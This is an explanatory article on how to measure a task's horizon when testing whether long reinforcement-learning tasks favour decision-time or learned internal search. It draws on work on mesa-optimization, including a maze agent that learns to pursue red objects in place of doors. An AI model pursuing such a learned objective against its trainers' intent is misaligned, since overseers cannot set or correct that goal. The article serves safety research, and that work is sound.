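# How to define task horizon when testing whether long tasks need search

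## What task horizon and decision-time search mean

A task's horizon is roughly how far ahead an agent's decisions have consequences that matter. Decision-time search means comparing possible futures after seeing the current state to choose the next action, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of continuations before each move. An agent can instead act without search, using a reactive policy, which is a learned mapping from observation to action that runs without an external planner. One conjecture in AI safety is that longer tasks make decision-time search more valuable, so training on them may favour neural networks that learn to search internally.

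The reasoning comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer". Whether training produces one depends partly on the task. Simple rules solve tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays it does not need search. The paper hypothesises that search helps in chess, Go and shogi because their environments are diverse and branching. A search only has to find the best action for the current position, while a heuristic fixed in training has to work for every position the network may meet.

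They give a small model of this. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can itself apply x bits while it runs costs training f(x) bits, and training must spread the remainder over all N instances. Each instance therefore receives

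(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and they assume that training picks the x that makes this largest. If each extra bit of run-time search costs more than the last, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N, so more instances mean more internal search. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. Episode length appears nowhere in it.

Their other argument, about compression, relates more directly to length. For a single maze that is "sufficiently long and complicated", a general path-finding procedure has a shorter description than a list of every turn, so a training process biased towards short programs might find the procedure even if that maze is the only one in training. (A penalty on running time pushes the other way, towards heuristics worked out in advance.) But the argument depends on the maze being complicated as well as long, since a long maze with no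 turnings has a very short description. The conjecture about length therefore extends what Hubinger and colleagues argued, and it needs its own evidence.

Whether long tasks need search matters to alignment because a network that searches has an objective, and training does not set that objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate competently to the red objects. If task length alone made training more likely to produce internal search, training agents on longer tasks would raise the odds of this kind of failure, even if the tasks hardly varied. If the cause is some other property that tends to accompany length, step count is the wrong measure for developers to track.

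### The basic vocabulary

The usual formal description of such tasks is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to a terminal state or a time limit.

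The return is what the agent tries to maximise, the sum of rewards from now on with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. This gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action together, in which case it is called a Q-function. A model of the environment predicts which state and reward will follow a given action.

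How far ahead an agent must search depends on both the task and what the agent has already learned. Suppose an agent has an accurate model and an exact value function for the best possible policy. It can use the model to try each action, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and choose the action with the highest total. One step of lookahead is then enough, however long the task. Without the value function, and with the only reward at the end of the task, the same agent must simulate all the way to the end to tell a good first move from a bad one. Most trained agents fall between these two cases because their value functions are accurate for some states and wrong for others.

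### Having a model and searching with it

The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is often confused with the one between decision-time search and background planning. The first depends on whether an agent has a model, and the second on when it uses the model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a decision-time planner as one that uses the model to improve its behaviour directly while it interacts with the environment, and a background planner as one that uses the model to improve itself when it is not interacting. Background planning produces a better policy or value function, which the agent can then act from without search.

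MuZero, the system that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, learns a model and searches with it. It turns the current observation into an internal state, then rolls that state forward under different actions, predicting rewards, values and likely next moves as it goes. The procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of simulated futures and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best so far. Only then does MuZero act. At the next step it searches again. (It also trains its policy on the results of these searches, so the search does double duty.)

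DreamerV3 also learns a model but acts without search. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train three networks together: a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from imagined 16-step trajectories that the world model generates, and the critic estimates the value of what comes after the last step. The agent uses these trajectories only for training. In the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning".

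This agent is also hard to reconcile with the simple version of the conjecture. Hafner and colleagues ran it on Minecraft, where each episode takes place in a new randomly generated world and can last 36,000 steps, and getting a diamond requires working through a sequence of 12 items. Every agent they trained discovered diamonds within 100 million steps of experience. So a very long task on unfamiliar layouts does not strictly require external search. Search could still help, because an agent that discovers diamonds may be far from finding them in every episode, and Hafner and colleagues did not report Minecraft runs in which the same trained agent also searched.

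Treating "model-based" as if it meant "searches" leads to bad inferences. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer, a model-based agent, substantially outperforms PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, across all their domains. Neither agent searches when it acts, so someone who confuses the two terms would wrongly count this result as evidence for search. Testing decision-time search requires comparing agents that differ in it, and the results of such comparisons are mixed. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning in the classical versions of the two methods. In the modern versions it did as well or better, both when the agent learns and plans together and when it has to transfer to a new task.

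A model-free agent may also use search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) found evidence of internal plans in a network with no explicit world model.

### Three definitions of a long task

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, criticizes the literature for using its small set of terms very loosely. Three definitions matter most for the question about search.

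- The discount horizon is 1/(1−γ), the usual conversion of a discount factor into steps, which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99.
- Episode length is the number of decisions from the start of a task to its end or time limit.
- Solution depth covers measures taken from the solution itself, chiefly solution length, the number of actions in the shortest successful plan, and lookahead depth, the number of steps ahead an agent must examine, given what it uses to judge the states it reaches, to pick the right next action.

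The planning horizon of a search algorithm differs from all of these because it is a setting the engineer chooses. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control that re-plans at every step, plans only 3 steps ahead in its official configuration, according to *HaM-World* (2026). It can plan so briefly because a learned value function estimates the reward after those steps.

The definitions can give different horizons for the same real task. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues used γ = 0.997, a discount horizon of about 333 steps, on episodes up to a hundred times longer. Two toy tasks show the difference more clearly.

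### A corridor and a puzzle

The corridor is a straight line. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit 200 steps away, so moving right is always correct.

The puzzle takes 8 steps, with 4 possible actions at each, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. Exactly one earns the reward, and the agent gets no feedback on its choices before the last step. Each episode has a new puzzle, and all the information needed to solve it is visible from the start.

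| Measure | Corridor | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon at γ = 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Episode length, playing perfectly | 200 | 8 |
| Solution length | 200 | 8 |
| Lookahead depth with no value function | 200 | 8 |
| Lookahead depth with a value function that has learned "closer to the exit is better" (corridor) or nothing useful (puzzle) | 1 | 8 |
| What search adds to a trained reactive policy | nothing | potentially almost everything |

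In the corridor, a policy that has learned to go right succeeds every time, so search cannot improve on it. The same is true if the corridor is 2,000 steps long. In the puzzle, a reactive policy that has not learned to work out solutions succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts. With an accurate simulator and time to use it, the same agent can check every sequence in at most 87,380 simulated moves (4 + 16 + 64 + ... + 65,536) and then play the right one.

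The corridor is 25 times longer than the puzzle by both episode length and solution length, even though search helps more in the puzzle. The two tasks have the same discount horizon, but only because they use the same γ. Changing γ to 0.9 in the corridor and 0.999 in the puzzle makes the discount horizons 10 and 1,000, without changing the correct action anywhere in either task.

Counting possible sequences doesn't show whether a task needs search either. The corridor has 2²⁰⁰ sequences of 200 moves, and an agent moving at random would find the one that goes straight to the exit about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The corridor can therefore be extremely hard to learn by blind trial, but an agent that has learned it doesn't need to search. The difficulty of learning a long task is separate from its need for search.

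The puzzle must be a fresh instance, meaning a layout the agent did not meet in training. If the environment reused a single layout, training could store the answer, which takes 16 bits. Hubinger and colleagues' N also matters here, because a policy that stores answers needs up to 16 bits for every unrelated layout, while one rule works for a corridor of any length. The puzzle must also be visible, because a search can only simulate what the agent knows. If the correct moves depended on something hidden, the agent would need exploration or memory, and we could learn little about horizon from a poor result for search.

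Both toy tasks resemble actual benchmarks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs of Vending-Bench, in which a language model manages a vending-machine business, that exceed 20 million tokens but consist of simple decisions. This is close to a corridor. Sokoban is closer to the puzzle because the whole board is visible, the moves are deterministic, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues found internal plans in a Sokoban network, so a network might also learn to solve the 8-step puzzle by itself. External search would then add little because the network would already be planning internally, which is the outcome the safety conjecture predicts. A small benefit from external search can therefore mean either that the task needs no search or that the network has learned to do the search internally.

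For this purpose, a good definition of horizon must predict search gain, which is the rise in performance when a trained agent may search while acting, with its weights unchanged. The prediction must hold when all else is equal, including training data, computing budget and tuning effort. Lookahead depth gets the two toy tasks right only in the table row that specifies a value function. Without one, it too gives the corridor a much longer horizon. A number for lookahead depth therefore means little unless we know how the agent evaluates the states it reaches. We must also be able to compute the number before running the search comparison, because a measure derived from the gain can't predict it.

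## Measuring horizon by the discount factor

The discount factor, γ, is the easiest of the three measures to obtain. It is a single number in an agent's configuration, and anyone can convert it into steps before running an episode. It is less certain whether γ predicts the result of a search comparison, largely because it is used in two ways. It can define what counts as a good score, or it can be a setting that engineers adjust until an agent learns well.

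### Converting a discount factor into steps

The discount horizon is the sum of the weights that the return puts on all future rewards:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

which is 100 when γ = 0.99. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has the same return as an agent that collects 100 such rewards at full weight and then nothing. That is the case for calling 1/(1−γ) a horizon. But nothing special happens at step 100. The first n steps hold a share 1 − γⁿ of the total weight, and for n = 100 this is only 63%, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the discount horizon.

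Other conversions summarise the same curve differently. The half-life is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, n = ln(½)/ln γ, or 69 steps. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, counts the steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which is log_γ ε rounded up. With ε = 0.05 the logarithm is 298.07, so 95% of the weight lies within about 298 steps. (Leike calls this the "ε-effective horizon". It is unrelated to the effective horizon of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, which combines lookahead depth with a count of random rollouts.)

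*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) matches average delays instead. With γ = 0.99, the average delay of future rewards, weighted by their discounts, is γ/(1−γ) = 99 steps. A window that counts the next h steps equally and ignores everything later has an average delay of (h−1)/2. The two are equal when h = 2/(1−γ) − 1, or 199 steps.

| γ | Discount horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | 95% of the weight | Hilton and colleagues' h |
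|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 28 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 298 | 199 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 997 | 666 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,994 | 1,999 |

For γ near 1, the columns stay in nearly fixed proportion: the half-life is about 0.7 times the discount horizon, h is about twice it, and the 95% span is about three times it. The choice of formula therefore never changes which of two discount factors gives the longer horizon, but it can change whether a given reward falls inside that horizon. The corridor's exit is 200 steps away, which at γ = 0.99 is twice the discount horizon, almost exactly Hilton and colleagues' h, and well within the 95% span.

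The 95% span is arguably the most relevant to search because it comes with a guarantee. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum, a planner that looks 298 steps ahead and ignores the rest loses at most 5% of the largest possible return. This guarantee is of little use where rewards are rare. At the start of the 2,000-step corridor, such a planner finds no reward within its 298 steps and has no reason to prefer right to left. The bound still holds, because the discounted value of the exit from there is only about two billionths of a point. But if the agent is scored on whether it gets out, the same behaviour counts as complete failure.

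### Discounting as a chance of ending

More concretely, γ can be read as the probability that an episode continues after each step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks with undiscounted rewards and a random episode length H. A reward at step h counts only if the episode lasts that long, so its expected contribution is weighted by P(H ≥ h). Maximising the expected total reward is therefore equivalent to maximising a discounted sum over an endless task, with P(H ≥ h) as the weight on step h. If the episode has the same chance 1 − γ of stopping after every step, P(H ≥ h) is γ^(h−1), which is ordinary discounting.

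With γ = 0.99, an episode has a 1% chance of stopping at each step. Episodes then last 100 steps on average, half end by step 69, and 95% end by about step 298.

This reading applies only when the agent doesn't control the episode length. In Mandal and colleagues' set-up, chance draws the length at the start of each episode, and the agent doesn't know it. They contrast this with tasks where the agent tries to reach a designated state and its policy affects how long that takes. Mazes and puzzles are of this second kind. A better agent finishes them sooner, and they have no constant chance of stopping to convert into γ. An average episode length of 100 on a puzzle benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the task has γ = 0.99. Even when chance sets the length, Mandal and colleagues note that using the average as a fixed horizon fails for heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few episodes are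 extremely long.

### Frames, decisions and tokens

We can't interpret a discount factor without knowing what counts as a step. Many video-game agents choose an action and repeat it for four frames. If γ is 0.99 per frame, the discount over one decision is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, and the discount horizon is about 25 decisions. If γ is 0.99 per decision, the horizon is 100 decisions, or roughly 400 frames. Two papers can therefore report γ = 0.99 on the same game and have horizons that differ by a factor of four.

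The gap can be much larger for language models. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens per turn and its designers discount by 0.999 per token. The discount horizon is 1,000 tokens, but the discount per turn is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, which gives a horizon of about two and a half turns. The decision is usually the right unit for questions about search, because a planner branches only where the agent has a choice. Counting the frames between choices makes the horizon longer without adding any options to search.

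### The discount that scores and the discount that trains

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes an evaluation discount from a guidance discount. The evaluation discount determines how good a policy is, and the guidance discount is the one an algorithm uses to find a policy. For a learning agent, the guidance discount is the training discount. The two can differ, and only the evaluation discount is a property of the task.

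Raising the evaluation discount factor γ can change which action is best, and raising it further can change it back. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the best choice therefore goes from left to right and back to left. But three steps of lookahead are enough to evaluate both branches at any γ.

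Many benchmarks do not discount rewards at evaluation. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the objective is often an undiscounted sum of rewards over a limited time, and they cite well-known Atari results, which are raw game scores with a limit of five minutes per game. For such a benchmark, γ = 1 and 1/(1−γ) is infinite, whether the game needs foresight or only quick reflexes. The finite number that people quote as the task's horizon comes from the training discount, so it describes the agent, and another agent on the same benchmark may have a different one.

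### Why a lower training discount can help

An agent often does best when its training discount doesn't match the way it is scored, for reasons that have little to do with how far ahead the task requires it to look.

The simplest reason is that the training objective differs from the evaluation objective. Van Seijen and colleagues call the resulting difference in score between the best possible policy and the policy that is optimal under the training objective the "metric gap". They measured it on three small tasks, each scored on undiscounted reward over 12 steps. In task A, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, so high discount factors do best. In task B, the agent can collect a small object and a large one. With a high γ, it takes a longer route to reach the large object first and runs out of time before it can collect both. With a low γ, it takes the small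 object first, which makes the route short enough to collect both. In task C, wind pushes the agent left with a 40% chance regardless of its action, and it must weigh the risk of being blown into a penalty against a detour. An intermediate γ works best there, but it can't close the gap completely because the best action depends on how much time remains, which a policy optimal for an endless discounted task doesn't take into account.

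All three tasks have the same 12-step limit. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that the best discount factor depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Scarce data is another reason. Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates a model of its environment from samples and then follows the policy that is optimal in that model. They hold the reward function fixed and ask how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. When γ = 0, only the policy of taking the largest immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. The set only grows as γ rises. With S states and A actions, it eventually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, under a mild condition on the rewards. For 10 states and 2 actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024. A larger set gives the agent more ways to fit the noise in a small sample,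 just as a flexible curve can pass through every noisy data point and predict the next one badly.

Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The cost of being short-sighted is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward. This is just the difference between the two discount horizons multiplied by R_max, so training at 0.9 for a task scored at 0.99 costs at most 90 R_max. The other part bounds the cost of planning with a wrong model. It rises with γ and shrinks as the number of samples grows. An intermediate γ therefore gives the smallest total, and this best value moves up with more data.

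To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and scored policies at γ = 0.99. They estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories and tried training discounts from 0 to 0.99. As the training discount increased, the loss first fell and then rose. For the same environments, the best training discount rose on average with the amount of data but always stayed well below 0.99. Cross-validation, which picks γ by testing policies on held-out data, performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size, though they warn that a small held-out set gives a biased estimate of a policy's value.

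Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in decision-time search. UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, samples simulated trajectories from the current state up to a maximum depth. On RockSample, a standard planning benchmark with hidden information, episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They varied the depth up to 20, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories. An intermediate depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. The simulator was accurate here, so the errors came from sampling too few trajectories.

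Changing γ can confound comparisons of search with reactive policies. Jiang and colleagues note that planners like UCT usually set their search depth to 1/(1−γ). An experimenter who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in such a planner to lengthen the task therefore also makes the search ten times deeper. If the simulation budget stays fixed, the result may get worse because the budget is too small for the deeper search.

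Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more exact account for temporal-difference learning, which trains a value function by moving each state's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They prove that training with a lower γ produces the same sequence of parameters as training with the evaluation discount γₑ and adding a penalty

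λV(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

provided the rewards are multiplied by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05 and the rewards grow by 10%. Lowering the discount is thus a form of regularisation, which means discouraging extreme estimates so that the learner doesn't fit noise.

Amit and colleagues' experiments on small random grids support this. Lowering the discount factor γ helped most when data was scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process mixed slowly, meaning that its starting state affected later states for a long time. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters gave similar gains in these grids. Amit and colleagues then trained agents on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks, and scored them on undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 were best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally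 did better with fewer steps, although results varied widely between tasks. If a parameter penalty can give similar gains without changing γ, a gain from lowering γ is poor evidence that the task had a short horizon.

A discount factor that is too low can also ruin learning on a task where the optimal behaviour is the same for every γ. Van Seijen and colleagues show this on a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end, where always going left is optimal. A learner with a separate entry for each state succeeded at every discount factor. When the learner's features grouped neighbouring states together, performance collapsed below some threshold γ, even though the features could represent the correct values exactly. Wider groupings raised the threshold.

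Van Seijen and colleagues propose that low discount factors can hurt performance because the difference in value between the best and second-best action varies too much across states. The usual explanation is that these differences are too small, but they saw no significant change when they made the rewards 100 times larger, which also makes every difference 100 times larger. In the corridor, the advantage of moving right at γ = 0.9 is more than a billion times larger next to the exit than near the start, while at γ = 0.99 it is only about seven times larger. A method that learned values on a logarithmic scale, which evens out the differences, did much better at low discount factors. So if a corridor agent fails with γ = 0.9 and succeeds with γ = 0.99, this doesn't mean that the corridor requires lookahead, because the agent may just have had trouble representing the values.

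### The best discount on particular tasks

Since the best training discount depends on the task, one could measure a task's horizon by training at many values of γ and choosing the one that performs best. Samiei and colleagues did something close to this in 2026 with tabular agents in small grid worlds where the agent could see the whole grid. In a foraging task, the agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items on a 25-by-25 grid, and the best discount horizons were 16 and 32 steps. In a task with one distant goal, 40 lava cells and a limit of 2,500 steps, good values ranged from 32 to 512. In a four-room task with a large reward that disappears after a time, the best value was 128, and anything from 32 to 128 was competitive. These results average only five random seeds per task.

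So the foraging task had twice the time limit of the goal task and, if anything, a shorter best discount horizon. Time limits and best discounts can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders. The layout of the rewards seems to matter more. When Samiei and colleagues placed the 40 items in two tight clusters, the best discount horizon was about 16 steps, and when they scattered the items more widely it was about 32. Fewer items also favoured longer horizons. (Turning takes a step in these grids, so 16 steps cover fewer than 16 cells.)

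*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) examines how the discount factor affects the balance between bias and variance. Its results support the idea that shorter planning horizons might be beneficial, especially when the agent sees only part of the state. Hiding information from an agent does not bring its rewards closer, so if it lowers the best discount factor, that factor reflects how reliably the agent can estimate the future as well as how far off the consequences are.

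The discount factor that works best in training is a poor measure of a task's horizon because it depends on the amount of data, the learning algorithm, the features and the observations. Finding it also requires training the agent many times.

### A longer horizon with nothing to look ahead to

Hilton and colleagues ran an experiment that almost completely separates the discount horizon from the need for lookahead. They turned MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, into a reinforcement learning task with episodes that never end. At each step the agent labels a randomly drawn digit and immediately receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Each draw is independent of everything that came before, so the agent's answer has no effect on which digit comes next.

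They then lengthened the horizon by changing only the learning algorithm. The agent used generalised advantage estimation, set to credit each reward to every earlier action, multiplied by γ for each step of delay. They chose γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) for values of h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is 0 and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and each label also gets credit or blame for the agent's performance on many later, unrelated digits. They repeated this with convolutional networks from 1/64 to 8 times a default size, each trained for 2²⁵ (about 34 million) interactions.

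The extra credit is pure noise, and they work out how much of it there should be. For a simple policy-gradient method on a task with independent steps, the covariance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π the noise from crediting actions with rewards they didn't cause. Neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 at h = 1 and about 254 at h = 256. A learner can cancel a c-fold increase in variance by using c times as many samples per update, so the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should be roughly a constant plus a term proportional to h.

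The number of interactions each network needed to reach 99% training accuracy closely followed a straight line in the horizon h, with an intercept. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number of interactions fell as h grew. The researchers suspect this was caused by a problem with their training settings, perhaps the learning-rate schedule.

In this task, the best policy is always to label the current digit, so looking beyond it didn't help at any h. An agent with a simulator that returned the rewards could try all ten labels and keep the one that scored, but this takes one step of lookahead whether h is 1 or 256. As the discount horizon grew from 1 to about 128 steps, training required more resources, but the lookahead depth never exceeded 1.

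A careless search comparison on this task could still suggest that longer tasks need more search. Suppose someone trained agents at h = 16 and h = 256 on the same number of digits, too few for either to master the task. The agent at h = 256 would probably make more mistakes, leaving more for the one-step simulator search to correct. Search gain would then rise with the discount horizon, but only because the h = 256 policy had learned less from the same data.

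Hilton and colleagues speculate that task horizon, in a more general sense than their h, depends on how long rewards are delayed relative to the actions the agent is currently learning, and that this delay may increase during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. On this view, γ sets only an upper bound on the task horizon. The MNIST task shows how loose this bound can be. The bound is also soft, because discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero. For example, a corridor agent with exact values and γ = 0.9 still moves right for a reward 20 discount horizons away.

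The experiment also bears on "effective horizon length", a confusingly similar term that Ajeya Cotra used in a 2020 report on forecasting transformative AI to estimate how much data training would require. As Hilton and colleagues describe it, this quantity scales linearly with data requirements and also accounts for sparse rewards, noise and other difficulties. Their result supports the linear relationship but adds a constant term, so doubling the horizon doubles the data only once that term is negligible. They say it is unclear whether this happens in realistic tasks. Either way, Cotra's quantity concerns how much data training needs, which, as in the corridor, is separate from whether the task needs search.

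The discount horizon appears in a theoretical argument for planning, in which Dong and colleagues use 1/(1−γ) to construct a simple environment with a very complicated optimal policy. The complexity comes from how that environment behaves, and the corridor can be given the same γ.

### What to report

A study that describes its tasks by discount factor should report both the evaluation discount and the training discount. If the evaluation discount is 1, as it often is, the study should also state the time limit, because without one the horizon is infinite. The training discount should be listed with the agent's other settings. If the planner has its own discount or maximum depth, the study should list that separately and state whether it changes automatically with γ.

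Each discount also needs a unit, such as frames, decisions, tokens or turns. If the unit is smaller than a decision, the number of units per decision is needed too. Giving γ is safer than giving only a horizon in steps, since readers can then apply their preferred conversion. "A horizon of 200 steps" could mean γ = 0.995 by the usual formula or γ = 0.99 by the formula of Hilton and colleagues.

The study should also explain how it chose each value. An evaluation discount might come from a real chance of interruption, a benchmark's rules or habit. For a training discount, the study should report the values tried, the data used to choose among them and whether every agent had the same search over values, because tuning γ for only one agent gives it an unfair advantage. A sufficient entry might read: "We scored agents by undiscounted success within 500 decisions. We trained them with γ = 0.99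 per decision, and each decision lasted four frames. We chose γ from 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on 50 validation layouts, separately for each agent and with the same number of trials."

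## Measuring horizon by episode length, turns or human hours

Measuring a task by episode length only requires counting, but the count for the same task can differ greatly depending on the unit, the rule for ending an episode and the agent. A long episode can also make a task harder to learn, or easier to fail by accident, without making search more useful.

### Frames, decisions and time limits

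Dota 2 is a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the game's world champions. A game lasts about 45 minutes and runs at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame and controls each hero with a separate copy of the same network.

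| Unit | Approximate length of one game |
|---|---|
| Frames | 81,000 |
| Decisions for one hero | 20,000 |
| Decisions for the whole team | 100,000 |
| Minutes of play | 45 |

Even when horizon is measured in decisions, the count in many tasks depends on how well the agent plays. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the episode ends when the pole falls, so better agents have longer episodes. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so better agents have shorter ones. Suppose an agent using search solves a maze in 40 steps and a reactive policy takes 200. The maze's measured horizon is five times as long if it is based on the reactive policy's runs. A search comparison should use a length that doesn't depend on the agents being compared, such as the time limit or the number of steps a fixed reference agent takes.

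Ending episodes early also reveals information about the reward. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, warns that this can make evaluations "deeply misleading". In MountainCar or CartPole, an algorithm that has to infer the reward only needs to learn whether each extra step is good or bad. The documentation cites a case where an imitation algorithm reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. It recommends fixed-length episodes for such research.

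Fixed-length episodes cause a different problem. Suppose an experimenter pads every episode of the 8-step puzzle to 200 steps. The puzzle now has the same episode length as the 200-step corridor, but its last 192 decisions have no effect.

A time limit can be part of the task or just a convenience in training. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that the two cases need different treatment. Suppose an agent in a corridor has a real limit of 250 steps and is 100 cells from the exit. It can get out with 150 steps left but not with 50. These situations have different values, but the agent can't distinguish them without a clock, so Pardo and colleagues say its observations should include the remaining time. If the limit exists only to vary the agent's experience in training, reaching it doesn't end the task. A learner that treats the limit as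 the end will wrongly estimate that no rewards could have followed. A comparison between search and a reactive policy can be misleading if only the planner has access to the clock.

Changing the time limit on training episodes can also change how well an agent learns. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. When an initial policy ran for 20,000 steps on Ball-in-Cup, a simulated ball-catching task, the choice of time limit substantially affected how often it reached the goal. Across tasks, the number of times an initial policy reached the goal correlated positively with performance after training. The paper recommends tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning system. An experimenter who raises the limit to create a "longer" task may therefore change how often the agent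 finds a reward without changing the shortest solution.

### Whether longer episodes need more data

In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal posed the open problem of whether long episodes make learning inherently harder. They compared tasks lasting H steps with contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. They measured difficulty by the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. For every known algorithm, the number of episodes proven to be enough grew at least in proportion to H. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that no algorithm could avoid this growth.

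Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted the conjecture for tabular problems, where the states and actions are few enough to list. With S states, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ, their algorithm needs a number of episodes of at most the order of

(S³A³ log²H / ε³) × log(SA/ε) × (S²A log(HS/ε) + log(1/δ))

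The episode length H appears in this bound only inside logarithms, so lengthening episodes from 100 to 10,000 steps multiplies the bound by at most 8. A bound proportional to H would grow by a factor of 100.

The proof first shows that the learner only has to consider a limited set of policies. Wang and colleagues round every transition probability and reward to a fine grid and take the best policy for each resulting problem. At least one of these policies is nearly optimal for the real task. The set is enormous, but the number of episodes needed to evaluate the policies depends on the logarithm of the set's size, which grows only with log H.

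The algorithm needs even fewer episodes because it reuses data. For each state and action, it keeps a list of observed outcomes. To try a new policy, it looks up the policy's action in the current state, takes the next unused outcome from the list for that state and action, and moves to the state recorded there. It plays a real episode only when the lists are too likely to run out.

The result depends on scaling the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose each of 1,000 steps could give a reward of up to 1. The total could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and an error of 0.1 would correspond to 0.0001 on the original scale. The number of samples needed to estimate an average grows with the square of the range of the values, so the same ε could require a million times as many episodes. Most of that increase would come from requiring greater relative accuracy on longer tasks.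 Wang and colleagues limit only the total, so the whole reward may come from a single step. Their result therefore covers tasks like the corridor, with one reward at the end.

The result also depends on counting training in episodes rather than steps. A 10,000-step episode has a hundred times as many steps as a 100-step episode, so an eightfold rise in episodes is an 800-fold rise in steps. If two agents train for the same number of steps, the one with longer episodes gets fewer episodes.

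Another condition is that the number of states, S, stays fixed as H grows. This suits a task where the agent keeps returning to the same states, because longer episodes then supply more data about each one. Extending the corridor from 200 to 2,000 cells adds states as well as steps, and because the bound contains S⁵, it rises by a factor of at least 100,000. The bound is a ceiling on the data required, and a real learner may need far less. A table for the 8-step puzzle would need tens of thousands of states for a single layout, and a new set for each new layout.

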